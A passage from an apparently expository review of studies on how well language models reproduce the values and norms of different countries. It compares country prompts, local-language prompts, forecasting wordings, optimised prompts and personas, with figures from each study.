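So a real citizen could do slightly worse than the models did with the optimized prompt, and a ratio of 1.94 is not evidence that models represent a country badly.

The 6.14 needs a different explanation. On the same assumptions, random answers would score about 2.4 if the national averages were near the middle of the scale. To reach 6.14, a model's answers would have to be almost the full length of the scale away from the average on nearly every question. It's hard to see why models would do so much worse than guessing, even if they are poor at imitating countries. A mismatch in the data, such as options coded in opposite directions for models and people, seems at least as likely.

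Neither ratio shows whether naming a country helped, because the comparison doesn't include the model's answers when no country is named. A fairer test would average many replies for each country, or use the model's probabilities as Durmus and colleagues did, and compare the result with those answers.

### Letting models answer freely

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) tried open questions because multiple-choice formats cause so many problems. It prompted five models to answer the ten questions of the cultural map as a 52-year-old married man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York, using four formats. Two formats offered the usual options, in the original or reverse order. In the other two, the model responded to a statement such as "Abortion is always justifiable", either taking a clear stance or answering freely. GPT-4o then matched each free answer to a survey option, and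 it agreed with the researchers on about 96% of the 200 answers they checked.

The researchers conclude that models match a country's survey answers better when they have more freedom. Averaging their English results over the five models shows only a small advantage. The scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for answers that are nearly right:

| Format | Germany | Bangladesh | US | Average |
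|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual options | 69 | 73 | 59 | 67 |
| Reversed options | 71 | 73 | 55 | 66 |
| Open, clear stance | 60 | 78 | 69 | 69 |
| Open, free | 72 | 72 | 67 | 70 |

A three-point difference means little with only ten questions. The Bengali results are unusable because 15 of the 20 published scores are identical to the English scores one column to the left, which looks like a copying error.

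Individual models' results changed much more between formats. For the US, Llama 3.3 scored 47 with the usual options and 78 when it had to take a clear stance. GPT-4's score fell from 74 to 49 when the researchers reversed the options. So the format can determine which model looks best for a country, even though it hardly affects the average.

The study also used Hofstede's 24 questions, and all the statistically significant correlations came from open formats. But in English only three of 60 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

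Open questions also have problems. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury note in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that writing an answer is inherently harder than choosing one, so a poor result may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than bias. Models can also avoid the question. They gave no classifiable opinion in 5% to 7% of the open answers for Germany and the US, but always gave one for Bangladesh. Kabir and colleagues suggest that this reflects the value Germans and Americans place on personal choice, and some answers did call religion a private matter. But others were disclaimers that an AI has no opinion, which do not reflect German attitudes.

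### Placebo prompts

When naming Jordan in a prompt changes a model's answers, any other extra words might have changed them too, so the change doesn't prove that the model used information about Jordan. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) tested for this by including prompts that serve the same purpose as a placebo in a medical trial. Some of their prompts mentioned a person's country, name, food or word for a relative. The placebo prompts mentioned a disease, hobby, favorite programming language, favorite planet or house number, which should have little or no effect on cultural judgments.

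One study added either cultural or irrelevant details to prompts, using 30 examples of each kind of detail, five prompt wordings and 50 questions from each of four datasets. Two datasets covered etiquette and culture-dependent reasoning, and the other two covered science and basic moral judgments. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed their answers about as much after irrelevant details as after cultural ones. Only GPT-4 roughly followed the expected pattern of responding more to cultural details.

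Some of the changes were absurd. Llama was asked to judge a statement by someone who had picked a neighbor's prized roses. Answering as a learner of the programming language Groovy, it judged the statement acceptable because the grammar was correct, but as a learner of Java, it treated the statement as a moral issue and judged it unacceptable. Even cultural cues had inconsistent effects. On science questions, mentioning India changed 7 of Llama's 50 answers, while mentioning biryani changed 14.

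In the published abstract, Mukherjee and colleagues doubt cultural prompting only for models that aren't stable enough when a prompt contains arbitrary details. That fits the much better result for GPT-4. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) also used placebo prompts, with GPT-4o and Claude. The placebo prompts did not notably change how well the models matched annotators from particular demographic groups, compared with prompts that gave no information about a person.

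The placebo test also measures only how much answers change, not whether they move closer to what people in the named country think. A house number in the prompt might change as many answers as a country name, even if only the country name brings them closer. Tao and colleagues measured this distance, averaging over ten wordings, and found that cultural prompting reduced it for most countries.

A placebo effect is still possible. The model's default answers are at one edge of the cultural map, so anything that moves them toward the middle will bring them closer to the average country. Even an irrelevant detail in the prompt, such as a house number, might do this. Ruling this out requires prompted answers that are closer to each country than the middle of the map is.

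The four models that Daryani and colleagues tested pass this check on average. When the prompt named a country, their answers were much closer to that country's position than the center of the map is. A general drift toward the middle can't produce that result, so the models must have used information about the countries.

Results of the World Values Survey have been public for decades, so a model may have learned the published figures themselves. It could then reproduce a country's averages without being any better at applying that country's values to a letter or a business decision. In that case, a test based on the survey would be reliable but not valid for most practical purposes.

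### Everyday norms in 90 societies

A newer survey is a useful check because models have had less opportunity to learn its results. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings collected in 2023 and 2024 from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviors, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, are in ten situations. Models estimated the average rating in each society.

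The researchers first tested GPT-5. They then publicly registered two of their findings as predictions before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they couldn't pick whichever results looked best afterwards. One prediction, that the models would make societies look too similar, was correct. The differences between societies in the models' estimates were only 43% to 49% as large as in the survey.

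The researchers tried two other prompts on a sample of 30 situations. One asked directly how appropriate the behavior was, without mentioning a survey, and the other used a scale from 0 to 100. The models understated the differences with both of these and with the original prompt. Noise in the human data doesn't explain the understatement, since correcting for that noise raised the figures only to between 47% and 54%.

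The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. For a typical situation, the correlation between their estimates and the survey ratings was only 0.23 to 0.33. Together, the two results show how little the country name contributed. Compared with assuming that all societies are the same, the squared error in the estimated differences is roughly

1 + k² − 2kr

where k is the size of the estimated differences relative to the real ones, and r is the correlation. With the average figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro (k = 0.47, r = 0.33), this comes to 0.91, a 9% improvement. For Claude Opus 4.6 (k = 0.47, r = 0.23) there is no improvement at all. Exaggerating the estimates to give them the right spread would make them worse, because so many point in the wrong direction.

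Results were better than average for some behaviors, especially kissing and flirting. The human ratings are also imperfect, because none of the samples were nationally representative and, on average, 70% of participants in a society were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 about students specifically and compared its answers with students' ratings, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

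The study also casts doubt on the idea that the Western default comes mainly from the cultural map's ten questions. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the US, and for the fourth the US came second. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the UK were also among the closest. When the default ratings were compared with what people in each society had actually said, the US ranked only between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. The models seem to default to their own estimates of American views, which aren't especially accurate.

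### Which results hold up

The most robust finding is that default answers lean Western, since this appears across wordings, models and questionnaires. Showing that one model is more secular than another takes much more evidence than a single run with one prompt tone.

There is good evidence that naming a country helps recent models on broad questions about values. The older GPT results for single countries are less certain. Naming Finland made GPT-4o's answers 2.23 units less accurate on average across ten wordings, a change too large to be likely from random noise. But all ten wordings were neutral in tone, and changing the tone alone shifted Mistral-7B's answers even more. Repeating the Finnish test in a friendly and a blunt tone would show whether GPT-4o's loss of accuracy holds across tones.

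Naming a country in the prompt adds little reliable information about everyday norms. A model may reproduce the positions of Jordan and Egypt on the cultural map but still be unreliable on whether Jordanians are stricter than Egyptians about behavior at work.

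## How results change with the language, role and design of the prompt

Tao and colleagues asked their questions in English and told the model to be an average person born and living in the country. A user could instead write in the country's own language, ask for a prediction about its people, or leave the wording to a program. For Jordan, the main options look like this:

| Way of asking | Example |
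|---|---|
| Local language | هل سيكون المزيد من احترام السلطة أمرًا جيدًا؟ (the authority question in Arabic, with no country named) |
| User's country | "I am from Jordan." |
| Playing a citizen | "Answer as if you are from Jordan." |
| Forecasting | "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" |
| Anthropological context | "Think like an anthropologist after long fieldwork in Jordan. Consider how people there see themselves." |
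| Software search | A program replaces "You are a citizen of Jordan." with wording it has tested |

The anthropological example is a condensed illustration of a longer prompt.

### Writing in the local language

If a model learned Jordanian views mainly from what Jordanians write, it should reproduce those views better when asked in Arabic than in English. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tested this on ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. They used 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire in 11 languages, and paired each language with one country. One version of the prompt, in the local language, asked for the perspective of "a human". Another, also in the local language, named a nationality, and a third named the nationality in English.

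The researchers also tried prompts that didn't specify a perspective, but the models then switched between answering as a person and answering as a machine. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important because an AI doesn't need any.

For 23 of the World Values Survey questions, *LLMs and Cultural Values* gives the correlation between the models' answers and the average answers of people in each country. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models' high and low answers follow exactly the same pattern as the country's. The English prompt that asks for a human perspective can serve as the default. These are averages over the ten models:

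| Country | English, no country | Local language, no country | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
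| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

For the first seven countries, the average match rose from 0.17 with the default prompt to 0.29 with the local language, 0.39 with the country named in English, and 0.42 with both. Using the local language alone therefore helped about half as much as naming the country, and it added little once the prompt named the country. But prompting in Hindi improved the match with India slightly more than naming India in English did, and prompting in Russian without naming the country made the match with Russia worse.

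With every prompt, the models' answers remained biased toward those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. When the models answered in English as an Indian person, their answers correlated at 0.20 with Indians' answers and at 0.72 with Americans'. All ten models showed this bias, including the Chinese ones. Japan probably belongs to this group because Japanese people's answers to these questions resemble those of people in the other three countries.

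The Arab perspective moved the models' answers furthest from this default. It lowered their correlation with the Netherlands to 0.17, but the answers then matched Iran (0.67) better than Egypt (0.48). They seem to fit roughly the right region but not the right country, although the Egyptian figure is based on fewer questions because interviewers in Egypt did not ask about homosexuality or sex outside marriage.

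The models' answers can also correlate with people's even when every one of them is too high. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always), Turkish respondents gave homosexuality an average of 2.08, and the models gave it 7.87 across the three kinds of prompt. For Brazil the figures were 4.95 and 9.85. On the ten moral questions in the study, the gap between the lowest and highest country was generally two to four times as large in people's answers as in the models'.

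English prompts did better when the researchers checked, one question at a time, whether the models ordered the 11 countries correctly. For the World Values Survey questions, the average correlation was 0.23 when the prompt used only the local language, 0.38 when it also named a nationality, and 0.44 when it named a nationality in English. For Hofstede's dimensions, the average correlations were 0.10, 0.28 and 0.53, in the same order.

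This is surprising because the models saw the survey's official translations, which don't always mean quite the same thing. The German question about casual sex, for example, specifies frequently changing partners. Germans answered that version too, so using it should have improved the match. A likely explanation is that changing the language also changes a model's answers in ways unrelated to the country. If every prompt is in English, those changes can't be mistaken for national differences.

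The benefit of prompting in the local language also depends on what a model learned from text in that language. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) had older models imitate individual survey respondents from Egypt and the US. Each prompt gave the person's region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Switching from English to Arabic raised GPT-3.5's match with the Egyptians from 47.1 to 50.2 out of 100. The same switch lowered the score of Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English, from 48.0 to 44.7. Even in Arabic, GPT-3.5 matched the Egyptians much less closely than it matched the Americans in English, where it scored 66.0.

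Fluency doesn't guarantee a cultural match either. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models' scores on language tests with how well their answers matched the opinions of people who speak the language. They left the country out of the prompt because users rarely mention their nationality. They asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic, and compared the share in favor with the real share.

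Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched local opinion better in all four languages. The OpenAI and OLMo models showed no consistent relationship between the two. An earlier version of the study covered only three Gemma and three OpenAI models, so one unusual model could change the result for a whole family. In that version, Rystrøm and colleagues also found that a model's consistency when they repeated a topic predicted cultural match better than its language skill did, so some apparent cultural mismatch may be noise.

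*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "explicit-implicit localization gap" for the difference between models' answers with and without a stated cultural context. Models often gave English-centric answers when prompted in other languages, but gave more local ones when the prompt stated the context. They had the local knowledge, but the language of the prompt was often not enough to make them use it.

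### Stating a country, playing a citizen or forecasting

A user can name a country in a prompt just to say where they are from ("I am from Jordan"), to give the model a role ("Answer as if you are from Jordan"), or to ask for a prediction ("How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?").

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares these prompts on four models: Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 countries, and wrote each prompt in a language of the country, such as Arabic for Jordan and French for Canada. They scored each prompt by

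directional alignment = distance of the default answer from people's answers − distance of the prompted answer from people's answers

The default is the model's answer to the English question with no country named. Distances run from 0 to 1, so a positive score means that the prompt brought the answer closer to the survey results:

| Model | Local language only | "I am from …" | "Answer as if …" | "How do you think someone …" |
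|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Of the three country prompts, forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three worked about equally well. Using the local language alone made the match worse for three of the four models.

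The scores are small, but so are the distances they reduce. GPT-5.4's answers started an average of 0.343 away from people's, so forecasting removed 21% of the distance, compared with 9% for playing a citizen. For Gemini, forecasting removed 20% and playing a citizen 16%. For Qwen, the figures were 11% and 6%.

No prompt could have reduced the distance to zero, because the researchers compared a single answer with the full spread of people's answers. On the authority question, even the best single answer would be 0.16 away from the Egyptian responses. Forecasting therefore removed a larger share of the avoidable error than the percentages indicate.

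Forecasting changed answers more than playing a citizen did, and a larger share of the change was toward the survey results. With GPT-5.4, playing a citizen moved answers by 0.193 on average and brought them 0.031 closer to the survey results, while forecasting moved them by 0.261 and brought them 0.073 closer.

The researchers suggest that post-training has less influence on forecasts because the model is predicting somebody else's answer. A model given a role is still prompted to answer in the first person, and post-training strongly influences how a model answers for itself. This explanation is plausible but untested. Every prompt also ended with an instruction to choose the option closest to "your view" if unsure, so even the forecasting prompt partly asked for the model's own view. Forecasting might work better still without that phrase.

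The size of forecasting's advantage over playing a citizen is uncertain. The 21,008 answers work out to one per model, question, country and prompt, so small differences may be chance. Gemini's result also covers fewer questions, because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecasting prompts, against 97% for GPT-5.4. Many of its refusals were in Arabic. But forecasting did better in all 13 countries for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and in 11 of 13 for Qwen, which would be unlikely by chance.

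Poor scores for "I am from Jordan" aren't necessarily a fault, because someone who mentions their country while asking whether divorce is justifiable may not want to hear what their compatriots think. But all four models changed their answers when the user mentioned a country. GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.166 on average but ended up only 0.007 closer to the survey, so a user who mentions a country may get a different answer that is no more typical of it.

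### Which countries and topics improved

The gains were largest for countries far from the models' default. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen all improved most for Jordan. Forecasting brought GPT-5.4 only 0.010 closer to Great Britain, 0.018 closer to Canada and 0.025 closer to the US, and it moved Qwen away from all three. For those countries, about 40% of Qwen's scorable answers got worse and only about a quarter improved. Playing a citizen had a similar weakness, making GPT-4o less accurate for Finland and Switzerland on the cultural map.

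Religion was the easiest topic. On questions about religiosity, such as the importance of God, forecasting brought GPT-5.4's answers 0.384 closer to people's average, Qwen's 0.360 and Gemini's 0.266. Answers about gender roles also improved, though less evenly. GPT-5.4 overstated how egalitarian Argentina and Canada are compared with the world average, and understated how egalitarian Great Britain is. GPT-5.4 did well on redistribution and the responsibilities of the state, but Claude got slightly worse on these topics.

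Trust in institutions and views on democracy remained difficult to predict. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in India than the survey found, and missed the unusually high trust that people in China reported. Qwen's forecasts on trust and democracy were slightly worse than its default answers. Results on questions about fair elections and corruption also improved little or got worse.

The researchers think models handle large, well-known contrasts better than details about particular institutions. A model needs only a rough picture of Jordan and Canada to predict that Jordan is more religious, but it needs specific, recent knowledge to predict confidence in the Indian courts. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found a similar division with their own prompts. The models they tested ranked countries well on the importance of religion and on sex before marriage, but poorly on the importance of politics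 and on whether science has made the world better.

Models built for a particular language did not do better than general models. Jais, an Arabic model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), scored −0.022 when it forecast the answers of Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans, while the four general models scored between 0.036 and 0.121. Jais is much smaller than the leading general models, so this doesn't show that Arabic training is useless, but an Arabic model isn't automatically the better choice for questions about Arab countries.

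### Adding anthropological context

AlKhamissi and colleagues also introduced anthropological prompting, which tells a model to reason as if it had done long-term fieldwork among the people in question. The prompt explains the difference between an insider's view of a culture (*emic*) and an outsider's (*etic*), and adds that relationships have many layers and that personal experience shapes how people see things. It is meant to make the model consider who the respondent is before it picks an answer.

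AlKhamissi and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's answers matched those of respondents from underrepresented backgrounds more closely, and that the match varied less between social classes and levels of education. This result is appealing because a prompt that names only a country does not distinguish a laborer in Aswan from a doctor in Cairo.

The evidence is thin, however. GPT-3.5 did poorly in the placebo test by Mukherjee and colleagues, so any long passage might have changed its answers, not just one about fieldwork. A fair test would compare the fieldwork passage with an equally long one on another subject and use current models, many of which already reason before they answer.

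### Letting software search for the wording

All of these prompts depend on somebody's guess about what will work. Eren and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, repeated the cultural map test on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They first put "You are a citizen of X" in front of each question. Then they replaced that prefix with instructions found by DSPy, a programming framework that searches for better wording by adjusting the text of a prompt.

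A second model proposes instructions, and the model under test uses them to answer the ten map questions for a set of countries. The software then calculates the average cultural distance and uses it to guide the search for better instructions. Eren and colleagues tried two search methods. COPRO rewrites the instruction in rounds, each time starting from the best version so far, while MIPROv2 searches more widely and can also add sample answers. They ran each method with both a small model (Llama 3.2 1B) and a large one (GPT-OSS 120B) proposing the instructions.

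To check that the new wording worked beyond the countries used to find it, the researchers split the countries into five groups. They ran the search on four groups, measured the result on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been held out once. The optimized rows give the average distance for the held-out countries:

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
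|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 2.217 | 2.819 | 3.085 | 2.789 | 3.153 |
| Plain prefix | 0.973 | 2.006 | 2.008 | 1.688 | 1.778 |
| MIPROv2, small proposer | 1.496 | 1.229 | 2.182 | 1.844 | 1.770 |
| MIPROv2, large proposer | 1.350 | 0.818 | 1.499 | 1.369 | 1.364 |
| COPRO, small proposer | 1.206 | 1.295 | 2.400 | 1.700 | 2.015 |
| COPRO, large proposer | 1.021 | 1.163 | 2.250 | 1.695 | 1.860 |

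The plain prefix removed 56% of the distance for Llama 3.3 and between 29% and 44% for the others.

Optimization was less dependable. The optimized prompt beat the plain five-word prefix in only eight of the 20 combinations of model and search method, and one of those eight was practically a tie, so a method picked at random would more likely have made the answers worse. MIPROv2 with the large proposer gave the best result for four of the five models, and for Llama 4 it reduced the distance from 2.006 to 0.818. For Llama 3.3, the prefix beat every optimized prompt, though its lead over the best of them (0.973 to 1.021) is within the margin of error.

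The choice of proposing model mattered a great deal. With MIPROv2, the large proposer gave better results than the small one for every model. Khan and colleagues also got closer matches from an optimized country prompt than from a hand-written one.

Eren and colleagues held out countries but not questions, so the search could tune the instruction to the same ten questions they used to score it. If the models' answers about homosexuality and petitions were too far toward self-expression for most countries, an instruction that made all such answers more cautious would reduce the average distance, even for new countries, without adding any knowledge about them. The paper doesn't print the winning instructions, so readers can't check whether this happened. Testing the optimized prompts on other survey questions would show how much of the gain carries over.

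Results still differ between countries after optimization. With GPT-OSS 120B, the best search method brought answers 4.289 units closer to Jordan but only 0.142 closer to the US. This comparison included the countries used in the search.

### The prompt with the most support

The best-supported way to find out what people in a country think is to name the country and ask the model for a forecast, such as "What percentage of adults in Jordan would call greater respect for authority a good thing?" Asking for percentages, as Daryani and colleagues did, also lets the model describe a divided public. The support for using percentages is weaker than the support for forecasting, because nobody has directly compared percentage forecasts with single-answer forecasts on the same questions.

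English is a reasonable language for such a prompt, especially for comparing countries. However, the evidence comes from prompts that asked for a national perspective, and the forecasting experiment used only local languages. For a single country, asking in both English and the local language is a useful check, since a large difference between the answers is a reason to distrust both.

Using software to search for a prompt makes sense only for someone who has survey data from many countries and can test the resulting prompt on countries and questions left out of the search. Otherwise the plain wording is safer.

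Cultural prompting suits questions about religion, sexual morality and gender roles in countries whose views are far from the models' Western default. Even there, the ranking of countries is more reliable than the exact figures, because models tend to make conservative publics look too permissive. For Britain, Canada or the US, a country prompt adds little to the default answer. None of these ways of asking has made models a dependable source on trust in institutions, elections and corruption.

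## What a country label leaves out: variety, context and individual people

A model prompted with a country's name can match the country's average answer and still misrepresent everyone who lives there. Suppose that, in an invented country, half of the people rate divorce 1 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and the other half rate it 10. The model, prompted with that country's name, answers 5 half the time and 6 half the time. Both averages are 5.5, although nobody in the country answers 5 or 6.

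No citizen gives either of the model's answers, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 100 percentage points, the maximum. The model would probably fail on the task too, because someone who used it to prepare for a debate on divorce law would expect a moderate public and find two hostile groups.

A matching distribution doesn't guarantee good answers about individuals either. Another model that answers 1 or 10 at random, equally often, would match the country's distribution exactly. For any particular citizen, though, it would be right half the time and nine points off the other half. Its average error would be 4.5 points, the same as for the model that always answers 5 or 6. Reducing that error would require information about the citizen besides nationality.

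### How much simulated answers vary

Real models behave somewhat like the one that answers 5 or 6. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, which found that country prompts only partly recover national positions, also examined the spread of answers. The researchers had Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, simulate 2,000 people from each of four countries: Sweden, Moldova, Japan and Ghana. Real respondents from these countries are spread widely across the cultural map, but many of the simulated ones shared the same points.

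As a remedy, the researchers give the model the values of real people. They take one survey respondent's answers to the questions behind the cultural map and turn each answer into a short description. The model then answers a different survey question as a person with those values. The researchers average its probabilities over many such personas to get a prediction for the country.

They tested this with 12 models on the United Kingdom and nine countries at the edges of the cultural map. The value personas predicted average answers better than a plain country prompt for most combinations of model and country. The largest gains were for countries such as Ghana that have little training text. Personas based on age, sex and education did less well, as did raw survey answers used instead of descriptions. Adding the person's nationality to a value persona made only a modest difference.

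Some of this gain comes from extra information. A value persona for Ghana contains a real Ghanaian's survey answers, which the plain prompt lacks. The method therefore works only where somebody has already run a survey. The test questions also came from the World Values Survey.

Even with value personas, the answers varied much less than people's. The researchers therefore added a correction:

q ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(βr)

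Here p is the model's probability for an answer, r is the number of that answer on the scale, and q is the corrected probability. A higher T spreads the probabilities out. That alone would also pull the average toward the middle of the scale, so β restores the original average. The researchers chose T using other survey questions, and the corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones.

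The correction can widen a distribution but can't split it into two camps. If a model's probabilities have a single peak at 5 and 6, raising T can at most make all ten answers equally likely. In the invented country, 80% of the answers would still fall between 2 and 9, which nobody there chooses. The personas would have to separate the two camps.

It is doubtful how well models can simulate individual people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with those of the real participants. The synthetic answers were closer than real people's to the typical answer for a profile, but they barely reflected the individual behind it. The models also greatly overstated how well a person's stated values predict their other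 opinions. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini's, but only about a third in people's.

### Too similar and too different at once

Eriksson and colleagues found that models' estimates of everyday norms differed less than half as much between societies as people's ratings did. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, seem to contradict the finding that models understate differences between countries. They measured how far each country's distribution of answers lies from the average distribution of all countries, then divided the result for simulated people by the result for real ones. When the prompt named only the country, four open models scored between 184% and 501%, which means they exaggerated the differences. The researchers call this caricature.

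Both can be true, because answers that bunch together inflate this measure. Suppose every simulated Kenyan answers 5 and every simulated German answers 6. The averages are only one point apart, but the two distributions don't overlap, and the measure doesn't account for how close 5 is to 6. Real Kenyans' and Germans' answers could differ more on average and still overlap a great deal. The scores above 100% therefore don't show that the models exaggerated the difference between the averages.

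Giving each simulated person a detailed biography had the opposite effect, shrinking the differences between countries to between 14% and 59% of the human level. By the usual measures of error, this was still the best of the three methods in most of the tests. Chae and colleagues say the differences probably shrank because they drew the biographies from the same list of traits for every country. A simulated Indian and a simulated Australian were equally likely to have any given belief or lifestyle, and those details outweighed the country. So adding detail to a persona helps only if the details are as common in the simulated population as they are in the real one.

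### Descriptions from outside

A country label also tends to make a model draw on what outsiders write about the country. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this for groups within the United States. Online text rarely records who wrote it, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind. The researchers collected free-text answers from 3,200 people, some writing as themselves and some imitating a member of another group, and checked which of the two kinds of answer the models' answers resembled.

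The results differed between groups. Models playing non-binary people or people with impaired vision were mostly closer to the outsiders' imitations. Asked about immigration, one model playing a person with impaired vision began its answer with a statement that it could not see the border. When the question was what life in America is like, models playing White people also resembled outsiders, perhaps because White Americans seldom mention being White. This effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

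The models portrayed almost every group as less varied than it is. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible categories of opinion. Making GPT-4's choice of words more random didn't fix this, because its text turned into nonsense before the opinions became as varied as people's. Replacing "Black man" with a name typical of Black men usually brought answers closer to what Black men had written.

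These models were from 2023, and the labels were not countries. *A Tale of Two Identities*, by Venkit, Li and colleagues, provides somewhat closer evidence from an audit of personas generated by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. According to Penn State, the cues included nationality, and the self-descriptions of more than 1,500 personas used more stereotyped language than those of real people with similar backgrounds.

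In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) had five models write stories on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. They trained a program to recognize the nationality, then removed the most telling words until it no longer could. They had to remove 9% to 17% of the vocabulary. The remaining text shared more long word sequences across nationalities than the original stories had, which suggests that the models often put local names and food into the same plot. For 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the telling words were offensive on average.

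A teacher who wants to give the same lesson about honesty in several countries may prefer stories with a shared plot. But an Indian story that differs from an American one only by mentioning samosas is weak evidence that the model can write for Indian readers. The method compares words, so it would also miss differences in values expressed in similar language.

Models' descriptions of a culture also differ from what its people say matters. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared survey answers from nine countries with three models' descriptions of those countries. The models made nearly the same errors, overemphasizing some cultural markers and neglecting social life and values. Descriptions by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched the survey answers less well for countries culturally further from the US, but Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such trend. The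 survey answers are a slightly odd baseline, because 45% of what people mentioned fell under architecture and physical spaces. The question asked about "cultural artifacts" first, which may have made people think of temples and monuments.

Some communities don't fit a country label. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, asked models about nine peoples who live on both sides of China's southwestern border, such as the Hmong, whom China classifies as Miao. Models often confirmed a cross-border tie when asked directly but left it out when describing the community. DeepSeek-V3.2 reduced the community to a single national identity in 62.6% of its answers in Chinese, while GPT-5.1 did so in 10.1% of its answers in English. Missing knowledge usually didn't cause these omissions, so adding more facts to the training data might not fix them.

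### Choosing between cultures

A request for a breakfast suggestion may have several equally good answers, and it isn't a question about values. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) tested choices of this kind with 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Each question had four answers, each from a different one of 12 cultures. For breakfast, the options were eggs (from the US), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (the UK), but the models didn't see these origins. The study tested six models, each from a different developer: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3n E4B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek V3.2.

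The researchers asked every question in four ways:

| Added to the question | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each culture's share of choices, adjusted for how often it was an option | UK 18%, US 17%, Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria 3% each (equal shares would be 8.3%) |
| The user's location | Compliance: how often the model chose that place's answer | 43% to 57%, depending on the model (chance is 25%) |
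| The location and a wish for something locally appropriate | Compliance | 50% to 66% |
| One fact about each option, but no location | Change from the default shares | Almost none |

Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and Assam came last throughout. Even with the strongest prompt, the models chose the Northern Nigerian answer for users in Northern Nigeria only 41% of the time. Arora and colleagues call the remaining 59% "prior stickiness", which is 100% minus compliance.

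The paper concludes that prompting widens the gap between cultures, but this needs checking because the default and prompted gaps appear to be on different scales. The paper defines the gap as the average for the UK, the US, South Korea and China minus the average for the three lowest cultures. The reported gap rose for every model, from about 0.11 on average by default to about 0.17 with the strongest prompt, an increase the paper lists as a negative "reduction". The default gap compares each culture's share of all choices, which averages 8.3%. Given the published compliance rates, the prompted gap is too large to be a difference in such shares, but it is consistent with a difference in compliance, which averages 60%.

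Both can go on one scale, namely how often models chose a culture's answer when it was among the four options. With four options per question, a default share of 8.3% corresponds to 25% on this scale. The approximate figures are then:

| | UK, US, South Korea, China | Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria, Assam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 41% | 11% | 30 points |
| Strongest prompt, naming that culture's place | 65% | 48% | 17 points |

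On this reading, the gap narrowed by almost half. The three lowest cultures gained more from the prompt than the four favored ones but still trailed them. The paper sometimes describes the effect of a location on these cultures as near zero, but it measured that effect at 0.25 to 0.41, where 0 would mean no effect.

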